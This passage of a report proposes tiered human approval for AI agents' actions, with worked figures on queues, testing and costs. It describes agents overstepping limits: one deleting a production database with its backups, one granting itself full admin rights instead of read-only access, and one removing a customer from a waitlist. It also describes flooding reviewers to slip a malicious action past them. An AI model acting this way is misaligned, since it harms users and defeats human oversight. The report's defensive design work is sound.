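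These rules protect against stolen passwords as well as mistakes, because an intruder with one employee's password still needs another person's approval. A colleague who approves nearly every request might still stop one sent at 3 am in the name of someone on holiday. A vice-president would be less likely to know about the holiday. Two friends could still collude, and a busy colleague could approve a plausible request from an intruder, so the second person needs to be independent and attentive even when their rank doesn't matter.

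The companies' public descriptions don't include what happens if no second person is available in an emergency. Neither company has published how often colleagues refuse access or whether the rules have prevented a theft. Because the rules cover access, an employee or agent that already has it may be able to take harmful actions without asking a second person each time.

It is also unclear whether an AI could serve as the second party. Bengio and colleagues report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety evaluations, which can make it hard for people to understand and verify the oversight. Two copies of the same model would be poor substitutes for two independent people, because an argument that fooled one would probably fool the other.

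## A design for approval tiers for AI agents

An organisation can combine the most useful parts of these rules into four approval tiers for its AI agents. In the scheme below, software decides almost every case, and people review the few actions that could do lasting damage. Nobody has tested the whole scheme, and an organisation would need to replace the example numbers with its own.

### Sorting the actions

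The organisation decides in advance which tier each type of action belongs to, and software applies that rule to each action an agent is about to take. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and its partner agencies, also leaves this choice to designers and operators. Grigorev's agent would probably have chosen badly if it had set the tier for its own actions.

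Four questions determine the tier:

- Can someone undo the action, and at what cost? PocketOS's cloud provider made deletions far less dangerous by holding deleted data for 48 hours.
- How much harm could it do? The system an action touches is a better guide than the agent's confidence, and Amazon chose the changes for its 90-day programme that way.
- How long can it wait? A patient with a severe infection may need an antibiotic within the hour, but most deletions can wait until Monday.
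- Who has the information that would settle the matter? Senior approvers at the Argentine bank gave almost no weight to judgements they couldn't check, so a question about what the user meant should go to the user.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that reversibility depends on the action itself and how hard it is to undo in practice, whoever authorises it. A deleted database is just as hard to recover if an executive approved the deletion. But an irreversible action can also be trivial. ASD (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not reverse. Asking the user first might have prevented this, without any need for senior approval.

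### The four tiers

| Tier | Who decides | Typical actions | A case that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Software, which logs every action | Reading files, editing drafts, small refunds | Punjab's officers paid less when they could buy without prior approval |
| Owner | The person who gave the agent its task | Emails to customers, deleting test data | Claude Code's classifier mostly erred about what the user had agreed to |
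| Independent | A tested approver with no stake in the task | Production databases, large payments | Berg's risk managers cut the odds of mortgage default by about two-thirds |
| Two-person | A tested approver and an accountable executive | Rare, irreversible acts that could cripple the business | In Sah and Stiglitz's model, a second independent evaluator stops many of the bad projects that the first one passes |

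Huang and Zhou (2026) suggest a sensible order for the automatic tier in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*. Software first applies rules that forbid actions, then rules that allow them, and sends any action not covered by either to a person. A classifier like Claude Code's can come before that last step. Some actions should be forbidden no matter who asks for them. ASD's guidance, for example, would stop agents from changing their own privileges.

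The agent should not hold the credentials for the other three tiers. The system releases a credential for that one action only after the approver agrees. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for controlling agents, rates instructions in a prompt as the weakest place to enforce a rule.

The independent approver can be of any rank but needs to pass a test of finding planted faults, because years of experience did not predict who would gain from AI's help in the chest X-ray study. In the two-person tier, the executive adds a wider view and answers for the result. Both people open the evidence and record a decision before they see each other's. Otherwise the executive may approve an action without seeing the evidence, as senior officials did when they signed the Carter Page applications without seeing the FBI's files.

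### Ten thousand actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day. Of these, 9,800 run automatically, task owners decide 180, and independent approvers decide about 20. Two actions a week go to the two-person tier. In Anthropic's usage data, about 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, the company's agents would take 80 irreversible actions a day, and most would run automatically or go to task owners. That is reasonable if most of them are actions like sending routine emails.

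At the 0.4% rate that Anthropic reported, the automatic check would block about 39 harmless actions a day. The agent can then look for another way or appeal to the task owner, and these appeals might make up a fifth of the owners' 180 requests.

If 60 people own tasks, each gets three requests a day, far fewer than the 50 or more after which Anthropic's testers did worst. At ten minutes each, the 20 independent reviews take three hours and 20 minutes in total, which two approvers can share. If each decision costs $500, the two-person tier costs about $52,000 a year, so preventing one $1 million loss would pay for 19 years of it.

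### A deletion, a refund, a post and a shutdown

A database deletion can belong in any of the tiers. If the agent created a scratch database an hour ago and nobody else has used it, the automatic tier is enough. Deleting test data that colleagues have used requires the task owner's approval. Deleting a production database requires an independent approver if there is a backup that the same command cannot delete, and two approvers if there isn't. Grigorev's command, for example, deleted his automatic backups along with the database.

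The tier for a refund depends on its size, because the company can lose only the amount it pays out. A $40 refund to the original card can go through automatically, a $400 refund needs the task owner's approval, and a $4,000 refund needs an independent approver.

A public post is harder to assign to a tier because deleting it doesn't delete the copies. The task owner can approve a routine product notice, since the owner knows whether it is accurate. But a post about a data breach or the company's finances needs an independent approver from the legal or communications team, who may know of obligations the owner doesn't.

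Whoever is on duty should be able to shut down an agent or disconnect a hacked server without asking anyone. Restarting can usually wait, so an independent approver should sign off on it first. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) gives restarting a safety-critical industrial process as an example of an action that needs approval. Stopping a process can also be dangerous, for example when equipment is keeping a patient alive. In those cases, the organisation needs to work out a safe procedure in advance.

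### How long a decision takes

Suppose requests arrive at random and one approver handles six an hour on average. If λ requests arrive each hour, the mean time from request to decision, including the review, is

1/(6 − λ) hours

The formula assumes that review times also vary randomly, with many short reviews and a few long ones.

| Requests per hour | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 17 minutes |
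| 3 | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 1 hour |
| 5.5 | 2 hours |
| 6 or more | The queue keeps growing |

Random requests sometimes arrive in bunches, and an approver who is busy most of the day has little spare time to clear them. Twenty requests in an eight-hour day is 2.5 an hour. If the agents' work doubles, the mean time rises from 17 minutes to an hour. A second approver sharing the queue would cut it to about 12 minutes. If the single approver also received the task owners' 180 requests, the total would be 25 an hour, about four times what that person can handle.

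*Queue & AI* (2026) explains that spending extra time on one AI draft makes other tasks wait longer. If each review takes 12 minutes instead of ten, the approver can handle five an hour instead of six. If three requests arrive an hour, the average time to a decision then rises from 20 minutes to 30. An organisation that wants careful reviews should therefore pay for spare capacity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load for each reviewer. Above that limit, the organisation slows the work down, pauses low-priority agents or adds reviewers.

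*SARC* gives a formula for several approvers, but it covers only the wait before a review begins. It also sets a deadline for each decision, and the action is refused if nobody answers in time. In its example, an agent's purchase order for €50,000 or more waits up to ten minutes for a decision. If reviews also average ten minutes and vary as above, even an approver with an empty queue would miss the deadline on about 37% of requests. Most large purchases can wait a day, so a longer deadline would avoid many unnecessary refusals.

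### What the approver sees

A request to an independent approver or to the two-person tier has five parts:

- The exact action, including the command, the system it will change and the credential it needs.
- Its effects, as a list that software generates, such as Terraform's.
- A rollback plan that explains how to undo the action, how long this takes and when someone last tried it.
- The raw evidence beside the agent's summary, because infectious disease specialists gave worse advice when callers misreported laboratory results.
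- The strongest reason to refuse, from a colleague or a separate model, in the spirit of Berg's devil's advocate.

An incident Anthropic describes shows why approvers need to see more than the purpose of a request. Someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account. Anthropic's classifier detected the mismatch, but an approver who saw only "set up billing access" probably would not have.

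Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) suggests giving approvers short requests rather than long logs. A request can stay short without leaving out facts if it opens with a few lines and links each claim to its evidence. For high-risk actions, the framework also suggests that the approver write a justification before deciding, which takes little time at two requests a week.

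An approver also needs options besides yes and no. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes options such as narrowing what the agent may do and deferring the decision until some condition holds. The surveillance court often uses options like these. If an approver edits an action, *SARC* runs the automatic checks again, since the edit may have introduced a new problem.

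The record of the decision should follow the proposal in *ANASSA* (2026), a design for agents that work with maps and location data, and include the approver's name and role, the time, the evidence they opened and the exact version they authorised. The approval covers only that version. Just before the action runs, software lists the action's effects again and cancels the approval if the list has changed. A change like the one in Grigorev's state file would cancel an earlier approval.

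### Deputies, expiry and emergencies

Each approver needs a deputy who has passed the same test. In the war against Islamic State, the coalition had enough approvers to cover every hour only after it extended authority to colonels. But lowering the standard to fill a shift can lead to worse decisions, as it seems to have done when the trainees advised on evening antibiotic calls.

If no qualified person answers before the deadline, the action doesn't go ahead. *UPA* lets the organisation choose between ending the request and holding it. Holding suits most overnight requests, because the approver can decide in the morning and the agent can do other work until then.

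An approval for one action expires after an hour or a single use, whichever comes first. Longer permissions need limits. Tencent's coding agent, which IMDA presents as a case study, keeps permission to edit files for one session but can keep permission to run a command for the life of a project. If a later command resembles the permitted one but looks suspicious, the agent asks for permission again. The approver's credential expires after a year, or sooner if the approver fails a test.

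In an emergency, the person on duty can take any action on a short list without approval, such as stopping an agent, cutting a network connection or cancelling a password. The list favours reversible actions. If an agent has published a confidential file, for example, the person on duty makes it private at once and leaves deleting it for later. The emergency powers last an hour, and an independent approver reviews their use by the next working day.

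People will be tempted to use this path to avoid waiting, as some doctors did by ordering restricted antibiotics just after 10 pm. The organisation should therefore track how many emergencies each team declares and how many the reviewer agrees with. If a team declares ten a month and the reviewer agrees with two, the team is either misunderstanding the rule or evading it.

### Split, relabelled and flooded requests

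Two actions that are each permitted can together break a limit. *EAIR* (2026), a study of the risks that arise when a company's agents work together, gives the example of a support agent and a retention agent whose payments are each allowed but together exceed a cap. If the limit is $100 and each agent refunds the same customer $60, neither refund needs approval, even though they total $120. The payment system can prevent this by keeping a running total for each customer across all agents and sending the second refund to the task owner for approval.

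Combined actions are easy to limit for money, because amounts can be added, but harder to limit for information. Tallam's example is an agent that reads something confidential and later sends a message outside the company. Each step may be fine alone, so the system needs a record of the first to evaluate the second. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and listed limits on combined actions among the main unsolved problems.

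Labels need checking too, since FBI staff mislabelled more than 60,000 searches. Someone outside the requesting team can check a random sample every week. If 1% of actions have the wrong label, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The same person can look for an unusual number of refunds just below the limit, since Hungarian contracts clustered just below theirs. The system should also keep every version of a request and show the approver how many earlier versions there were, because loan officers at one bank changed applicants' details until the computer accepted the applicants.

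An attacker who controls an agent could also hide one malicious action among many harmless ones. Turan simulated this with the reviewer from the fatigue model, who tires. When the guard program escalated 88% of routine actions, adding 50 harmless ones got the malicious action past the reviewer 40% of the time. When it escalated 26%, the attack failed until the attacker added about 100. The exact numbers depend on an assumed rate of fatigue, but the results support limiting how many requests one agent can make in an hour. An agent that reaches the limit stops, and someone investigates why it made so many requests.

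### Testing approvers with planted requests

The organisation can measure the detection rate by planting dangerous requests among the real ones. As in Anthropic's experiment, approving a planted request must have no real effect. Approvers should know that tests occur but not when. Past near misses are a good source of planted requests, because test authors can otherwise plant only the faults they think of.

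If the independent tier receives one test a day among 20 real requests, it completes 30 tests in six working weeks. If one real request in 100 is harmful, approvers see six harmful requests a week, including tests, instead of one, which also gives them a reason to keep looking.

Suppose the approvers catch 24 of the 30. Their estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 92%. The low end is just above the 60% detection rate that justified approval in the database example when only one request in 1,000 was harmful. Thirty tests may therefore be enough to decide whether to keep the tier, but they aren't enough to rank two approvers who took 15 each. Catching 96 of 120 would give the same estimate with a narrower interval, about 72% to 87%.

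Planting dangerous requests can't reveal wrongful refusals, so a colleague should recheck a sample of the real requests that approvers refused. IMDA also suggests tracking how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond, and treats a low override rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping. Response time is more useful, because a careful approver may also rarely refuse, but someone who approves a database deletion in four seconds cannot have read the list of effects.

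The automatic tier also needs testing, with new cases each time. Anthropic strengthened its classifier using attacks from Apollo Research, a safety company, which then tested it on a separate set that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Testing only on the original attacks would not have shown whether the classifier had merely learned to recognise them.

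### Moving an action to another tier

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability. An organisation can use the cost-benefit test to work out how much evidence that takes. Suppose approvers catch 80% of harmful requests and wrongly refuse 5% of harmless ones, each review costs $50, a harmless action is worth $200 and a harmful action costs $10,000. Approval then saves more than it costs only when more than about 0.75% of requests are harmful. If a type of action had that harm rate, 400 requests in a row would all be harmless only about 5% of the time, so a run of 400 is good evidence for moving it down a tier.

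The same calculation for a $1 million loss requires about 40,000 harmless requests in a row, or 40 years at four per working day. A good record therefore can't justify removing approval from the most damaging actions. The organisation can instead make them less damaging, for example by adding a hold on deletions, and then sort them into tiers again.

An action type should move to a higher tier more easily than to a lower one. One serious harm or near miss is enough to move the whole type to a higher tier while someone investigates. A new model or tool also restarts the count, since the old record comes from a different agent. Approvals by task owners are weak evidence of safety, because users approve nearly everything. They should count towards the 400 only if someone has checked what the action did.

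### How other published tiers compare

Many published proposals have fewer levels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) suggests approving some actions automatically, notifying the user of others and requiring approval for the rest. The notification level is a useful addition to the automatic tier for actions the user can still undo. Roitman would also let the system learn its thresholds from users' behaviour. That is risky when people approve 97% of prompts, because a system that copied them would soon stop requesting approval.

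Surapani and colleagues would let agents read freely, have a server check intermediate operations, and ask the task's owner again before payments, deletions and external messages. This resembles the automatic and owner tiers. But it doesn't require anyone else to review an action on a production database, even when the owner is keen to finish, as Grigorev was.

ASD's guidance calls for several agents to approve an action when the stakes are moderate, and for a person to approve it as well when the stakes are high. Several agents can check thousands of actions cheaply, but copies of one model are not independent. It would be better to use different models and give them different evidence.

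*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system in which agents run scientific computing jobs. By default, an agent can work freely in the user's own project folder but must ask before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands. This is a good way to keep people from approving jobs out of a habit formed on less important prompts. But the system also has an "autopilot" level that doesn't ask for confirmation. In the four-tier scheme, users could switch off their own prompts but not those sent to an independent approver.

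### Delay and blame

Only 2% of the actions in the example wait for a person, but if risky actions are spread evenly, a job with 100 actions has an 87% chance of including at least one that waits. Most of these waits are for the task owner, and the job has about an 18% chance of needing an independent approver. In practice, risky actions probably cluster in certain jobs, so more jobs would avoid delay.

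Approving a bounded set of actions at once can save much of this time. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorises the records the agent may use and the most it may pay in total, and secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. The director makes one decision instead of hundreds, and that decision caps the total payment, which is the most important figure. This works for payroll because the company knows the right total in advance. It would work less well for repairs, where nobody knows beforehand what the agent will need to change.

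More approvers can also leave nobody feeling responsible. To avoid this, each person signs a different statement. The task owner confirms that the action serves the task, the tested approver confirms that the evidence supports the list of effects and that the rollback plan works, and the executive accepts the remaining risk. An investigator can then find out which statement was false and who could have checked it.

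These signatures do not determine who pays for the damage. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that technical records can show that an agent had permission to act without establishing who is legally responsible for the action. Before an agent deletes a customer's data, the company needs to agree with its lawyers and insurers on what the executive's signature means.
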